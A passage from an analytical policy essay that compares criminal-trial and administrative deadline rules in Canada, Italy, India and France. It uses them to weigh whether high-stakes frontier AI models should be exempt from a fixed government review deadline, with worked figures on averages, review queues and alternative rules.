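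Cromwell feared that the ceilings would be too high for most cases and too low for the rest. In British Columbia's provincial court, the median case in 2011–12 took 95 days and the average one 259, both far below 18 months. These figures exaggerate the gap, because about 95% of cases ended without a trial, but they support the point that a ceiling set for long trials puts no pressure on short ones. Officials might come to regard 18 months as normal, as reviewers at CFIUS seem to do with their 45 days. The majority replied that the ceiling wasn't a target, and that an accused person could still get a stay below it in a clear case. To get one, the accused has to show that they made sustained efforts to speed up the trial and that it took markedly longer than it should have. Cromwell objected that the first requirement has nothing to do with whether the delay was reasonable. By his reading of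 the decisions the majority had collected, superior courts before 2016 had found an unreasonable delay in 20% of the cases that took 30 months or less.

Applying *Jordan* to cases already under way could have led to a wave of stays. On 31 March 2010, more than 2,000 adult criminal cases in British Columbia's provincial court had been pending for over 18 months. After the Supreme Court changed the law in *R. v. Askov* in 1990, courts had stayed tens of thousands of charges in Ontario alone. The majority therefore let judges take account of the old rules in cases that had begun before *Jordan*, and still consider how serious the offence was.

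Cromwell also cited the United States as a warning, because fixed limits there had needed so many exceptions that lawyers argued about the exceptions instead of the delay. He expected Canadian lawyers to argue in the same way about whether a case was complex, which they later did.

### Four days over the limit

*Jordan is here to stay* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that by 2026 courts had stayed what the Supreme Court called a "troubling" number of serious charges, some in cases only days over the ceiling. It is hard to tell from the stays alone whether the ceilings have done more harm than good, because prosecutors who feared a stay may have finished many other cases sooner without news coverage.

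The Supreme Court of Canada returned to the subject in *R. v. Vrbanic* (2026). Prosecutors had charged 18 people after a two-year drug trafficking investigation that produced more than 10,000 audio intercepts, according to The Globe and Mail. To manage the case, they divided the accused into ten groups. Some of the accused wanted to challenge the warrants and wiretaps, which would take longer, so they got trial dates beyond the 18-month ceiling. Robert Vrbanic and Sarah Josipovic also got late dates, because prosecutors mistakenly believed they would join the challenge. Their lawyers accepted the dates and later asked for a stay.

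After a deduction for the pandemic, the delay was 18 months and four days. The trial judge granted the stay, and most of the appeal judges agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in December 2025 and sent the case back for trial. In reasons published on 29 May 2026, Chief Justice Richard Wagner kept both ceilings, although he had joined Cromwell's opinion against them ten years earlier.

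Prosecutors had asked for a broader rule that would let judges refuse a stay when a trial exceeded the ceiling only modestly. The Court declined, so even one day over the ceiling still violates the right unless exceptional circumstances justify it. But the Court restated the test for complexity. Prosecutors must first prove that the case is unusually complex and that they made a reasonable effort to keep the delay down. The judge then decides whether the complexity justifies the whole time from charge to the end of the trial, not just the days above the ceiling. A qualifying case must be exceptional but need not be rare, and the Court expected that more cases might now qualify.

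The decision is easy to defend, since four days seems a poor reason to abandon a trial after a two-year investigation of 18 people. But it is harder to reconcile with a narrow exception. The late dates came from a scheduling mistake, and accused people who weren't challenging the wiretaps had received dates below the ceiling. The complexity of the group's case thus excused a delay that these two people might have avoided. However, their lawyers could have pointed out the mistake when they received the dates, and such mistakes are more likely in a case with ten groups.

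The Court also removed an incentive to choose the faster track. Some accused people can choose between the two levels of court, and those with complicated cases had a reason to choose provincial court, where the prosecution had 12 months less to finish. Judges now assess the total time against the complexity of the case, whichever court hears it, so the choice should matter less. Any scheme with a longer tier creates the same kind of incentive if applicants can influence which tier applies.

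On the same day, the Court decided a second case, *R. v. Jacques-Taylor*, about defendants delayed by someone else in the same trial. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment on appeal* (2026) announced that scheduling conflicts in a joint trial may justify a delay beyond the ceilings. The majority reasoned that giving everyone a separate trial would take up courtrooms and delay other people's cases. McCarthy Tétrault lists four conditions. The joint trial must be in the interest of justice and must have caused the delay, the delay must have been unforeseen or reasonably unavoidable, and prosecutors must have taken reasonable steps to reduce it. American judges have long excluded a co-defendant's delays when counting time, so the decision moved Canada closer to the US rule.

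### Parliament changes the penalty

The Canadian government introduced its own reform, Bill C-16, in December 2025. It became law on 18 June 2026, three weeks after the two judgments, and most of it took effect on 18 July. It does not change the ceilings. Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) describes two changes to the rules on delay.

Courts must now consider remedies other than a stay when a trial has taken too long, and choose one that is appropriate and just. Previously, a stay was the only remedy they recognized. A judge might instead shorten the sentence of a person who is later convicted, although the department doesn't specify which alternatives it expects. The law also gives judges factors for deciding whether a case is complex, which focus on applications before and during the trial. Since the ceilings already allow for ordinary applications, a judge who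 treated every application as a sign of complexity would count the ordinary ones twice.

The new remedies let judges consider the seriousness of the charge again, if only indirectly. A judge who thinks a stay would be disproportionate for a charge of sexual assault can now consider a milder remedy, much as American judges can choose between the two kinds of dismissal. It is too early to know how Canadian judges will use this power. The Supreme Court has also not yet decided whether the constitution requires a stay for every violation. It left that question open in *Vrbanic* because neither appeal properly raised it.

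A milder remedy could make the time limit weaker or stronger. If prosecutors no longer lose the case when a trial is late, they may put less effort into finishing on time. But a very harsh penalty gives judges a reason to avoid finding a violation. Hopwood describes American appeal judges who would rather interpret the Speedy Trial Act loosely than overturn a conviction, and in *Vrbanic* the Canadian judges found that complexity justified a delay caused largely by a mistake. If a proportionate remedy were available, a judge could admit that the trial was late without letting the accused go.

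### An open exception or a high ceiling

| | US federal courts | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 70 days from charge or first appearance to the start of the trial | 18 or 30 months from charge to the end of the trial |
| Ordinary applications | Stop the clock | Count towards the limit |
| Complex case | Judge may postpone the trial, with no maximum | Prosecution must prove complexity and reasonable efforts; the judge decides whether the total time was justified |
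| Serious charge | No extra time, but affects whether prosecutors may charge again | No extra time |
| Crowded courts | No excuse | No excuse |
| Trial is late | Dismissal, with or without the right to charge again | Formerly always a stay; since July 2026 courts must consider other remedies |

The US limit of 70 days and the Canadian limit of 30 months differ less than they appear to, because the US count excludes most of the difficult parts of a case and the Canadian count includes nearly all of them. The hypothetical fraud trial that began after 1,000 days was on time under the US rule. If it had taken place in a Canadian superior court and lasted three months, it would have ended about 36 months after the charge, six months over the ceiling. Prosecutors would then have had to prove that the four defendants and millions of documents justified the delay.

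The advantage of the American method is that a judge usually decides on a postponement in advance, so the lawyers know how much time they have and can plan the work. Under the Canadian method, prosecutors can't be certain that a case is complex enough until a judge rules on an application for a stay, and by then it may be too late to speed the case up. Prosecutors in *Vrbanic* lost before two courts and won in the third. This uncertainty encourages prosecutors to stay below the ceiling, but a misjudgement can end a sound case.

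The bigger difference is who has to be persuaded. When both sides want more time, an American judge can grant it, and neither side will appeal. In Canada, an accused person whose case has exceeded the ceiling has every reason to ask for a stay, so the prosecution has to defend its use of the time against an opponent. The possibility of a stay also gives the accused a reason to let delay accumulate. Judges subtract delays that the defence causes, and *Jacques-Taylor* warned defence lawyers that passivity may now count against them.

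Both countries treat a case's complexity as a better reason for extra time than its seriousness. A court can check complexity early by counting defendants, documents and witnesses, and it directly affects how long the work will take. The NRC sets a second fixed limit for new reactor designs, but neither country sets one for complex cases. Canadian prosecutors who pass 30 months have to explain how they used the time, but they face no later deadline.

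## What happened when deadlines exempted a list of serious matters?

Canada's Supreme Court refused to treat a serious charge as a reason for extra time. Legislators in Italy, India and France instead decided in advance which kinds of cases would get more time or be exempt from the normal rule. Such a list can prevent arguments later, because both sides know from the start which rule applies. But in all three countries, officials who benefit from extra time helped write the list or decide whether a case belonged on it.

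### Italy's limit on criminal appeals

Appeals were the slowest stage of Italian criminal justice, taking about 906 days on average between 2019 and 2021. Every crime except the most serious has a limitation period that starts on the date of the crime. In 2022, appeal courts closed 32,992 cases, 27% of their total, because that period had run out. A 2019 reform stopped the period at the trial judgment for crimes committed from January 2020 on. This kept those cases from expiring during appeal, but it left defendants with no deadline for their appeals to end.

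In September 2021, Parliament added a separate time limit for appeals, Article 344-bis of the code of criminal procedure. An appeal court has two years to decide, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's top court, has one. If either court takes longer, the prosecution lapses and any earlier conviction no longer stands. A defendant who wants an acquittal can ask for the case to continue.

Corte di cassazione's *Gli orientamenti giurisprudenziali e dottrinali* (2023), a paper by the top court's research office, says the drafters hoped a rigid limit would push courts to organize themselves better. It also cites the legal scholar Marcello Daniele, who objected that most delays come from defects in the system that no individual judge controls. One such defect is the slow transfer of files between courts. The two years start 90 days after the trial judge's deadline for written reasons, whether or not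 the appeal court has the file. In Palermo in 2020, a file took an average of 236 days to get from the trial court to the appeal court, according to Gatta's *Riforma della giustizia penale* (2021). Counted from the judge's deadline, that delay would use up almost five months of the two years.

The law sets a standard time limit, with extensions and an exemption. The table excludes days when the time limit is paused, for example while an appeal court rehears evidence.

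| Type of case | Appeal court | Court of Cassation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 years | 1 year |
| Complex, any crime | Up to 3 years | Up to 18 months |
| Complex, crime aggravated by mafia methods or aims | Up to 5 years | Up to 2½ years |
| Complex, listed crime such as mafia membership, terrorism or organized drug trafficking | Extensions of up to a year, with no maximum number | Extensions of up to six months, with no maximum number |
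| Crime punishable by life imprisonment | No limit | No limit |

For repeated extensions, the case must involve a listed crime and also be particularly complex because of the number of parties or charges, or the number or difficulty of the questions it raises. Only the exemption for life sentences depends on seriousness alone. The judge has to give written reasons for each extension. If an appeal court grants one, the defendant has five days to challenge it before the Court of Cassation.

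### How the list changed in the summer of 2021

The draft that Justice Minister Marta Cartabia presented on 14 July 2021 was stricter. It allowed at most one extension, and only in complex cases involving a crime on a set list. The list included bribery and other corruption offences.

The Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), which governs Italy's judges and prosecutors, objected on 29 July. Its *Disegno di Legge AC n. 2435* (2021) points out that the list omitted many of the hardest cases, including environmental disasters, rail crashes, collapsed buildings, and deaths caused by medical errors or breaches of workplace safety rules. These cases often involve many victims and difficult technical evidence. The council also argued that a crime's seriousness has no connection with the time a court needs to judge it.

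Parliament dropped the list for the first extension, which judges can now grant for any complex case. It wrote another list for further extensions, which leaves out corruption offences. Complex rail-crash cases can therefore get one extension, as the draft had already allowed for corruption cases, and both kinds of case have a firm final date. Terrorism and mafia membership cases, which the draft limited to one extension, no longer have a firm final date.

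It is hard to tell how much the magistrates' objections contributed to the change. The parliamentary committee finished its text on 30 July, one day after the council adopted its opinion, so the opinion alone can't explain it. Gatta attributes the final law to difficult negotiations within a broad coalition whose parties had very different views of criminal justice and all had to give something up. The council had also asked for a basic limit of at least three years on appeal, extendable by up to two. Parliament granted three years only as a transitional measure, for appeals lodged by the end of 2024.

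### Serious cases at the back of the queue

The exemption for crimes that carry a life sentence copies an older rule, under which the limitation period for those crimes never runs out. The CSM thought the comparison was mistaken. Society's interest in punishing a murder doesn't fade, which is a good reason to allow a prosecution many years later. A limit on the length of an appeal instead protects defendants from years of uncertainty and victims from a long wait for compensation, and both have at least as much at stake in a murder case as in a theft.

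The council also predicted that overloaded appeal courts would hear the cases with deadlines first and postpone the exempt ones beyond two years, especially if the defendant wasn't in custody. Suppose a killing carries a life sentence only because of an aggravating circumstance, such as premeditation. The appeal judges reach the case after three years and find that the circumstance wasn't proved. The crime no longer carries a life sentence, so the ordinary limit applies, and it has already passed. The prosecution could then lapse because the court had relied on the exemption.

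The same could happen in AI review. If evaluators have 30 days for each ordinary model but no deadline for a dangerous one like Heron, they have a reason to put Heron aside whenever an ordinary model arrives. If they later decide Heron is below the danger threshold, the law has to specify whether its 30 days have already run out.

The CSM made this prediction before the law took effect, and the national averages can't confirm it because they combine exempt appeals with all the others. The council's objection to a uniform limit is easier to check because it follows from the rule. A robbery conviction could stand after a ten-year trial and three years of appeals, while one reached within days of the arrest would lapse after little more than two years on appeal.

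### Did the limit make appeals faster?

Criminal cases in Italy have become much faster. According to Istat's *Efficienza del sistema giustizia* (2026), a case that went through all three levels of court took 958 days on average in 2025, down from 1,392 in 2019. This 31% fall exceeded the 25% that Italy had promised the European Union by June 2026 in return for recovery funds.

But the limit came with a plan to add staff equal to two-thirds of the existing workforce. Gatta describes the plan as hiring 16,500 law graduates on temporary contracts to help judges prepare cases and clear the backlog, along with 5,140 technical and administrative workers. Parliament also simplified procedures and began to replace paper files.

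Civil courts offer a comparison, because they also got assistants but their appeals don't lapse. Istat reports that the average length of a civil dispute that went through all three levels fell 29%, from 2,512 days to 1,789. If the threat of losing cases had been the main cause of the criminal courts' improvement, they should have improved far more than civil courts. The comparison is rough, since civil courts had their own reforms and a higher target of 40%, and they made most of their gains in the Court of Cassation.

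The timing also makes it harder to attribute the change to lapsed cases. Under the transitional three-year limit, appeals generally couldn't lapse before October 2024, but they were already about 27% faster in the first half of 2023 than in 2019. The prospect of a lapse may still have sped up appeals before then, since appeal courts rearranged their calendars around the new deadlines and files took less time to reach the Naples court. These figures can't separate that effect from the help of the new assistants.

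The official measure has a weakness of its own. The Ministero della Giustizia calculates "disposition time" by dividing the cases still pending at the end of a period by the cases closed during it, then multiplying by the length of the period:

disposition time = (pending ÷ closed) × days in the period

A court with 900 pending cases that closed 365 in a year has a disposition time of 900 days. If another 100 cases had lapsed that year, it would have 800 pending and 465 closed, and its disposition time would be 628 days. The court would look much faster without having judged any more cases, so readers need the number of lapses to interpret the ministry's figures.

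The appeal courts' ordinary two-year limit is still untested, because it applies to appeals lodged since January 2025 and normally can't run out before early 2027. The top court is under little pressure from its one-year limit, since its recent disposition time was 77 days. Appeal courts may have fewer assistants by the time their limit can run out. Adnkronos' *Il Senato approva definitivamente il Decreto Giustizia* reports that Parliament extended the contracts of 1,350 temporary assistants only until 31 January 2027.

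Parliament may abolish the limit first. A bill that the Chamber of Deputies passed on 16 January 2024 would repeal Article 344-bis and let the limitation period run again during appeals. After a conviction, the period would pause for up to two years in the appeal court and up to another year in the Court of Cassation. The bill stalled in a Senate committee, which resumed hearings only in May 2026, according to Il Riformista's *La prescrizione è ancora ferma al Senato*. In April, Il Foglio's *Smartphone, prescrizione e poco altro. Cosa resta dell’agenda Nordio* (2026) had listed it as one of only three justice reforms the governing majority still hoped to pass. Salvini's *Prescrizione, FdI ora stoppa FI* (2026) reports that by late June one coalition party, Brothers of Italy, had delayed the bill until October at the earliest.

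Serious crimes would still get some special treatment after the repeal, because they generally have longer limitation periods. An appeal court with 15 years left on one case and 18 months on another would have good reason to hear the second, less serious case first.

### India's 60 and 90 days

Indian investigators who hold a suspect in custody have 60 days, or 90 for graver offences, to file a charge sheet, the report that sets out the case against the accused. If they miss the deadline, the suspect is entitled to release on default bail. The penalty is milder than in Italy, because the case continues after the suspect leaves custody.

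The 90-day period is a longer deadline rather than an exemption. Suppose a magistrate remands two suspects on 3 November, and the second is suspected of a more serious offence. Investigators have until 1 January to file a charge sheet against the first and until 31 January to file one against the second. The second suspect may spend 30 more days in custody, but both know when they can ask for release. An exemption like Italy's would give the second suspect no such date.

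The tiers also seem to have been stable. India recently replaced its code of criminal procedure, and the Supreme Court found the new default bail provision substantially similar to the old one, according to RawLaw's *Does an incomplete chargesheet set entitle an accused to default bail*. Parliament writes the categories, so investigators can't add an offence to the tier with the longer deadline, but they have a large say in which offence a suspect is accused of.

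Once the time runs out, each side may try to file in court before the other. SCC Online reports a case with the same dates as the first suspect's. The 60 days ended on 1 January 2026, and the investigators filed their charge sheet four days late, on 5 January. The accused had applied for default bail earlier that day.

### Charge sheets filed to beat the clock

Investigators can also meet the deadline by filing a charge sheet before they have finished the investigation. The leading case is *Ritu Chhabaria versus Union of India* (Murari, 2023). In it, a woman asked the Supreme Court to release her husband, Sanjay Chhabaria. The Central Bureau of Investigation, a federal police agency, had arrested him in April 2022 in a corruption case that hadn't originally named him. It listed him as a suspect in a supplementary charge sheet but did not file a final one, according to Scroll's *SC asks courts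 to defer pleas for default bail*.

In April 2023, two Supreme Court judges ruled that an agency can't file an unfinished charge sheet "only to deprive an arrested accused of his right to default bail". The government quickly asked the Court to recall the decision, arguing that it would inconvenience investigators. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *An Alarming Recall Order by the Indian Supreme Court* criticizes the Court for agreeing to send the case to a larger bench merely because the government's lawyers insisted. ThePrint's *Courts can hear pleas seeking default bail over non-filing of charge sheets* reports that on 12 May the Court told other judges they could still grant default bail when investigators had filed nothing in time, but need not rely on the April ruling.

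The legal position has been confused ever since. Deccan Herald's *SC rejects review plea of 2023 judgment disapproving filing of incomplete chargesheet* reports that the Court dismissed the CBI's petition to review the ruling on 31 July 2025. But Supreme Today's *Criminal Procedure & Bail Jurisprudence* says that a larger bench has put the ruling on hold and that the Chief Justice has promised to take up its status soon. Meanwhile, in a case that later reached the Delhi High Court (2025), a magistrate granted default bail in June 2025 because the police hadn't filed a complete charge sheet in time, and the complainant challenged the decision.

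In another case, the charge sheet was incomplete only in a trivial way. The CBI filed it on time, on 2 September 2025, but without the extra copies the code requires. Supreme Court Observer's *Eligibility for Default Bail* describes the dispute over whether this entitled the accused to release. The Supreme Court decided that it didn't. Missing copies are easy to supply later and, unlike an unfinished investigation, don't mean that the investigators needed more time.

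These rulings show that unfinished charge sheets are a problem, but not how common it is, because judges see only disputed cases. They also can't show how much faster investigators work under a 60-day limit than under a 90-day one. An AI law that capped review time would likewise have to define what counts as an answer. Otherwise, evaluators could file a one-page objection on day 30 and continue testing for months.

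### France's 1,632 exceptions

From 1864 to 2013, if a French authority didn't answer a request in time, the law treated its silence as a refusal, which the applicant could challenge in court. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed the general rule, so that two months of silence now count as consent. It took effect for the central government in November 2014 and for local authorities a year later.

The rule had exceptions from the start. During a French Senate debate in July 2013, its sponsors said it wouldn't apply where individual rights and freedoms, international commitments or public order were at stake. By the time the law passed, the exceptions also covered most financial requests, complaints, and requests from an authority's own staff. Ministers could add more by decree because of the "object" of a decision or for reasons of "good administration".

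*Proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers* (Lherbier, 2021), a report for a Senate committee, gives two counts of the procedures in which silence means consent. In April 2019, the government found that the number had risen from 303 to 1,148, or 38% of the total. After removing duplicates and defunct procedures from the official lists, the legal scholar Armand Desprairies counted 1,377, or 46%, against 1,632 to which the rule did not apply.

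| Reason silence still means refusal | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Category excluded by statute, such as financial requests | 185 |
| International commitments, national security, constitutional freedoms or public order | 672 |
| Ministers' decrees, for the object of the decision or good administration | 718 |
| Special rules outside the general law | 57 |
| Total | 1,632 |

The rule therefore has more exceptions than cases where it applies, but by Desprairies's count it still brought 956 new procedures under tacit consent.

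The largest group of exceptions came from ministers, whose own departments had to meet the deadlines. For example, *Décret n° 2014-1277 du 23 octobre 2014* (Journal officiel, 2014) contains the justice ministry's exceptions. Ministers had to consult the Conseil d'État, which is the government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court, but Lherbier concedes that the criteria for these exceptions are imprecise.

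Many of the 718 exemptions are easy to defend. Desprairies classed 345 as requests for which automatic consent makes no sense, such as passports or competing applications for the same thing. Another 132 rest on good administration, including 29 that concern the running of prisons and 14 in which officials feared a flood of requests. Ministers exempted the remaining 241 to protect major public interests or sensitive matters. Of these, 171 concern requests with a financial effect, far more than the 36 that protect health or the 15 that protect the environment or heritage.

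It is unclear whether the list kept growing after 2014. The government put the number of procedures under the rule at about 1,200 when the rule took effect and 1,148 five years later, but the two counts may not cover the same bodies. A 2015 Sénat review called for an audit and fewer exceptions. In a written question, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale cited studies suggesting that the exceptions excluded the great majority of requests. That is compatible with Desprairies's 46%, because he counted types of procedure rather than individual requests, so a permit that ten companies seek each year counts as much as one that a million people need.

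These counts also don't measure how long people waited, so they can't show whether the rule made officials faster or whether excepted requests became slower. Most excepted procedures still have a time limit, after which silence counts as a refusal that the applicant can challenge in court. That gives applicants more protection than an open-ended exemption like Italy's for life sentences.

France also uses longer and shorter time limits. Ministers can change the two-month period when a matter is urgent or complex. An employer who wants staff to exceed the maximum working hours gets automatic consent after 15 days, while an applicant for the register of court-appointed insolvency administrators has to wait 12 months. One ministry told the Assemblée nationale that 47 of its 144 procedures under the rule had a special time limit. Unlike an exception, a longer limit for a difficult procedure keeps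 automatic consent as the penalty for lateness.

In October 2021, Lherbier's committee rejected a senator's bill to abolish the ministers' power to make exceptions. One reason was that Parliament would have had two years to write several hundred justified exceptions into statute and might have forgotten some. Lherbier also warned that ministers could get around the bill by basing exceptions on public order or national security instead.

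### Who controls the label?

The French committee worried about relabelling, which is a risk wherever the reviewer can influence a case's category. In India, a graver accusation gives investigators 30 more days before the accused can get default bail. In Italy, an aggravating circumstance that raises the maximum penalty to life imprisonment removes the time limit on appeals. But prosecutors have other reasons to choose a serious charge, and the Indian rulings concern unfinished charge sheets, not inflated accusations. Italy's CSM warned that a case could lose its exemption, not that prosecutors would invent aggravating circumstances to gain one.

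People can disagree about whether a matter is exempt even when nobody is trying to manipulate the classification. The French government's 2019 report acknowledged that the public had no complete list showing for which procedures silence meant consent and for which it meant refusal. The official list of procedures under the rule has no legal force, according to AP-HP's *Circulaire du 13 novembre 2014* (2014). In a case about a large dairy farm known as the "farm of a thousand cows", a court in Amiens decided that the authorities' silence meant consent, but an appeal court and then, in September 2021, the Conseil d'État decided that it meant refusal.

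To find out whether officials relabel cases on purpose, researchers would need to compare how cases are categorized before and after a rule takes effect. In Italy, they could check whether prosecutors began alleging aggravating circumstances that carry a life sentence more often after October 2021, and whether judges rejected more of those allegations. A rise in both would suggest that prosecutors were using the exemption to gain time.

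## Should high-stakes AI systems be exempt from the time limit?

Most American plans for frontier AI review cover only high-stakes models, so exempting those models would have nearly the same effect as abolishing the time limit. Executive Order 14409 offers the government 30 days only with models whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold, and OpenAI's blueprint would send only the most capable models to CAISI.

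Legislators could exempt a narrower class, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a developer often wouldn't know at the time of filing whether the time limit would apply to its model.

There is more scope for exempting high-stakes systems when a scheme covers a wide range of AI systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European Union's rules for frontier models cover more models than any current US state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The EU's AI Act also regulates software that is much more ordinary. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Update*, its "high-risk" class includes certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and safety components in toys and lifts. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for most high-risk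 uses start on 2 December 2027. These duties include documentation and human oversight, but the Act doesn't generally require a government office to review each system by a set date.

If a government reviewed all these systems before sale, it could limit the review to 30 days for a program that sorts job applications and allow as long as the tests needed for a model that can attack a power grid. It would have to choose the label for exempt systems carefully, because the EU already calls the job-application program high-risk.

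### The case for an exemption

None of the leading American plans includes a review with no end date, so the case for one has to rest on arguments for a power to block dangerous models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should not reach the public, because the harm could be catastrophic and possibly irreversible. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that the government be able to "block or deter" deployments that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. If a mistake can't be undone, it is hard to justify releasing a model only because the evaluators ran out of time.

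Some dangers also have no accepted test yet. OpenAI wants developers to evaluate their models for cyber risks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for loss of control, and for progress towards AI that improves itself. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the last two. Evaluators would have to develop these tests first, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

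Extra days also help evaluators rule out rare failures. If they run the same number of tests each day and see no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after 240 days that is one-eighth of the bound after 30 days. But an exemption doesn't require them to keep testing the model throughout the extra days.

The supporters of blocking powers do not call for an open-ended hold. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible, and Anthropic warns against overly broad regulatory power. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further. Their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under a ban, developers would at least know that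 they could not release such a model, whereas an exemption from the time limit could keep a model off the market for years without anyone deciding that it should be.

### The case against

China's experience is a warning about reviews with no time limit. Its registry for public-facing AI services was meant to be a light requirement after deployment. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics, which turned registration into a licence. They could block a model by not answering, so they didn't need a new power to refuse it. The same thing need not happen in the United States, where courts and a free press constrain officials, but exempting high-stakes systems from the time limit would remove one safeguard against it.

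An unanswered application also gives officials leverage over the company that filed it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the informal American scheme is in some ways worse, because a formal agency would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Cato says the government relied on verbal evidence in the Fable 5 episode and reported no expert-led evaluation. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about GPT-5.5 the same way.

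The suspicion is understandable because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of Defense. Nobody has shown that the controls were retaliation, but under an open-ended review nobody could rule it out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in, release its own. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a model, but says any restriction should be temporary and come with public disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override.

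A deadline gives the developer a dated decision to challenge, though it doesn't prevent favouritism, since a biased official can still refuse a model within the time limit. If high-stakes systems are exempt, the law no longer defines when a review has taken too long, so their developers can't challenge a regulator's failure to decide.

Reviewers might also label a system high-stakes to get more time. Officials in Italy and India get more time when the accusation is graver, and AI reviewers would have even more control over how a case is classified. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. An exemption tied to that standard would also let the director decide whether the government had a deadline. Because the threshold is classified, a developer would struggle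 to argue that its model fell below it.

The exempt class might grow for reasons unrelated to review time. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds its own successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. If an exemption used the bill's definition, a loose reading could cover nearly every leading model.

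Finally, missed deadlines show legislators that a reviewer is short of staff. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government can't build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months, so it has to start before an emergency. If the hardest reviews have no deadline, Congress has less reason to notice the shortage. However, years of late chemical reviews didn't bring the EPA much more money.

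### An average that hides the delay

Suppose a reviewer finishes 40 reviews in a year. Thirty-six are routine and take 30 days each, and four are exempt and take 240 days each. The mean is

(36 × 30 + 4 × 240) ÷ 40 = 2,040 ÷ 40 = 51 days

The median is 30 days because more than half the reviews took exactly that long. The agency can truthfully announce that a typical review takes 30 days and that it met every deadline, since the exempt reviews had no deadline. But the four exempt reviews account for 47% of all the days that developers waited. If they had taken 480 days each, the mean would have been 75 days and the median would still have been 30.

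The mean can also mislead. If two of the exempt reviews are still open at the end of the year and the agency counts only finished ones, the average falls from 51 days to 41, so the delays make the agency look faster. To prevent this, the agency would have to report exempt and routine reviews separately and state how long each unfinished review has been open.

### A queue that never stops growing

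The 240 days are also likely to increase. Suppose the same reviewer has 50 staff-weeks available each month, where a staff-week is one person working for one week. It receives three routine models a month, and each takes 15 staff-weeks to review, so meeting the routine deadlines takes 45. That leaves five a month for exempt models. One exempt model arrives every three months and takes 30 staff-weeks, which averages ten a month, twice what is left.

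The reviewer therefore falls behind by five staff-weeks every month. If it works on the exempt models in order of arrival, this is what happens to the first four:

| Exempt model arrives | Work starts | Work ends | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | January | End of June | 6 months |
| 1 April | July | End of December | 9 months |
| 1 July | January of the next year | End of June | 12 months |
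| 1 October | July of the next year | End of December | 15 months |

Each model takes three months longer to get through review than the one before, although none is harder to test. At the end of the first year, nobody has started reviewing the July and October models. The delay will grow without limit if models keep arriving at this rate, while the figures for routine reviews stay perfect.

The queue grows because of a small staff shortage, equivalent to slightly more than one full-time evaluator. Each evaluator works a little over four weeks a month, so the reviewer now has the equivalent of about 12. Two more would add almost nine staff-weeks a month, enough to stop the growth and slowly clear the backlog. Real evaluators are less interchangeable than this calculation assumes, because a specialist in network attacks can't fill in for a biologist, and hiring either takes time.

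### The alternatives on the same numbers

The reviewer needs 55 staff-weeks a month and has 50, so it can't finish all its work under any deadline rule. The alternatives differ in which work goes undone and how soon anyone finds out. "Hard models" are the four models a year that would otherwise be exempt.

Suppose the law gives the reviewer a fixed 90 days for each hard model. In that time the reviewer has 15 spare staff-weeks, half of what each model needs. If models are released by default at the deadline, all four would go on sale half-tested. If they are held by default until the review is finished, January's model would be late on 1 April, so Congress would learn about the staff shortage after three months. A 180-day limit would give the reviewer enough time for January's model, but April's would be three months late because a longer deadline doesn't add staff.

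**Reasoned extensions.** A single 30-day extension, as in the American AI Security Act, gives the reviewer 60 days and ten spare staff-weeks, enough for a third of the work. If the law allowed any number of extensions, the reviewer would need five for January's model and 38 for all four. In most of those memos, the reviewer would have to admit that the evaluators were busy with something else. A law could rule out that reason, as the Speedy Trial Act does with crowded courts, but then officials would have a motive to call the case complex instead. Unlike a tier, extensions don't require anyone to classify the model at the start, so they suit a case like Heron's, where the danger appeared only on day 20.

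**Renewal on new findings.** The FRONTIER Act lets the government renew a restriction only on a new finding, and a review law could apply the same rule to a 90-day hold. By the end of March, evaluators would have done half the tests on January's model and would probably have something to report, so they could renew the hold and finish in June. But they wouldn't have started testing April's model by the end of its 90 days. With no new findings, that hold would lapse and the model would go on sale untested. The same pattern would then repeat, with a full review of July's model and no review of October's.

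This rule distinguishes a review that is making progress from one that is only waiting, which an exemption can't do. The drawback is that two hard models a year would go unexamined. Evaluators could also avoid a lapse by spending a few days on every model and reporting any finding, so the law would have to require that the finding be relevant to the danger.

In a staged release, the developer could give hard models to selected partners on day 30 while the review continued. Sexton recommends starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. The reviewer would still need 6 to 15 months for the four models, but the delay would do less harm because some users would already have them. If the partners' experience also cut the remaining work from 30 staff-weeks to 15, the reviewer could barely keep up. That reduction is a guess, and it depends on partners sharing what they find.

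Choosing the partners also gives officials power. The Center for American Progress points out that they could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does, which would make such a choice easier to detect.

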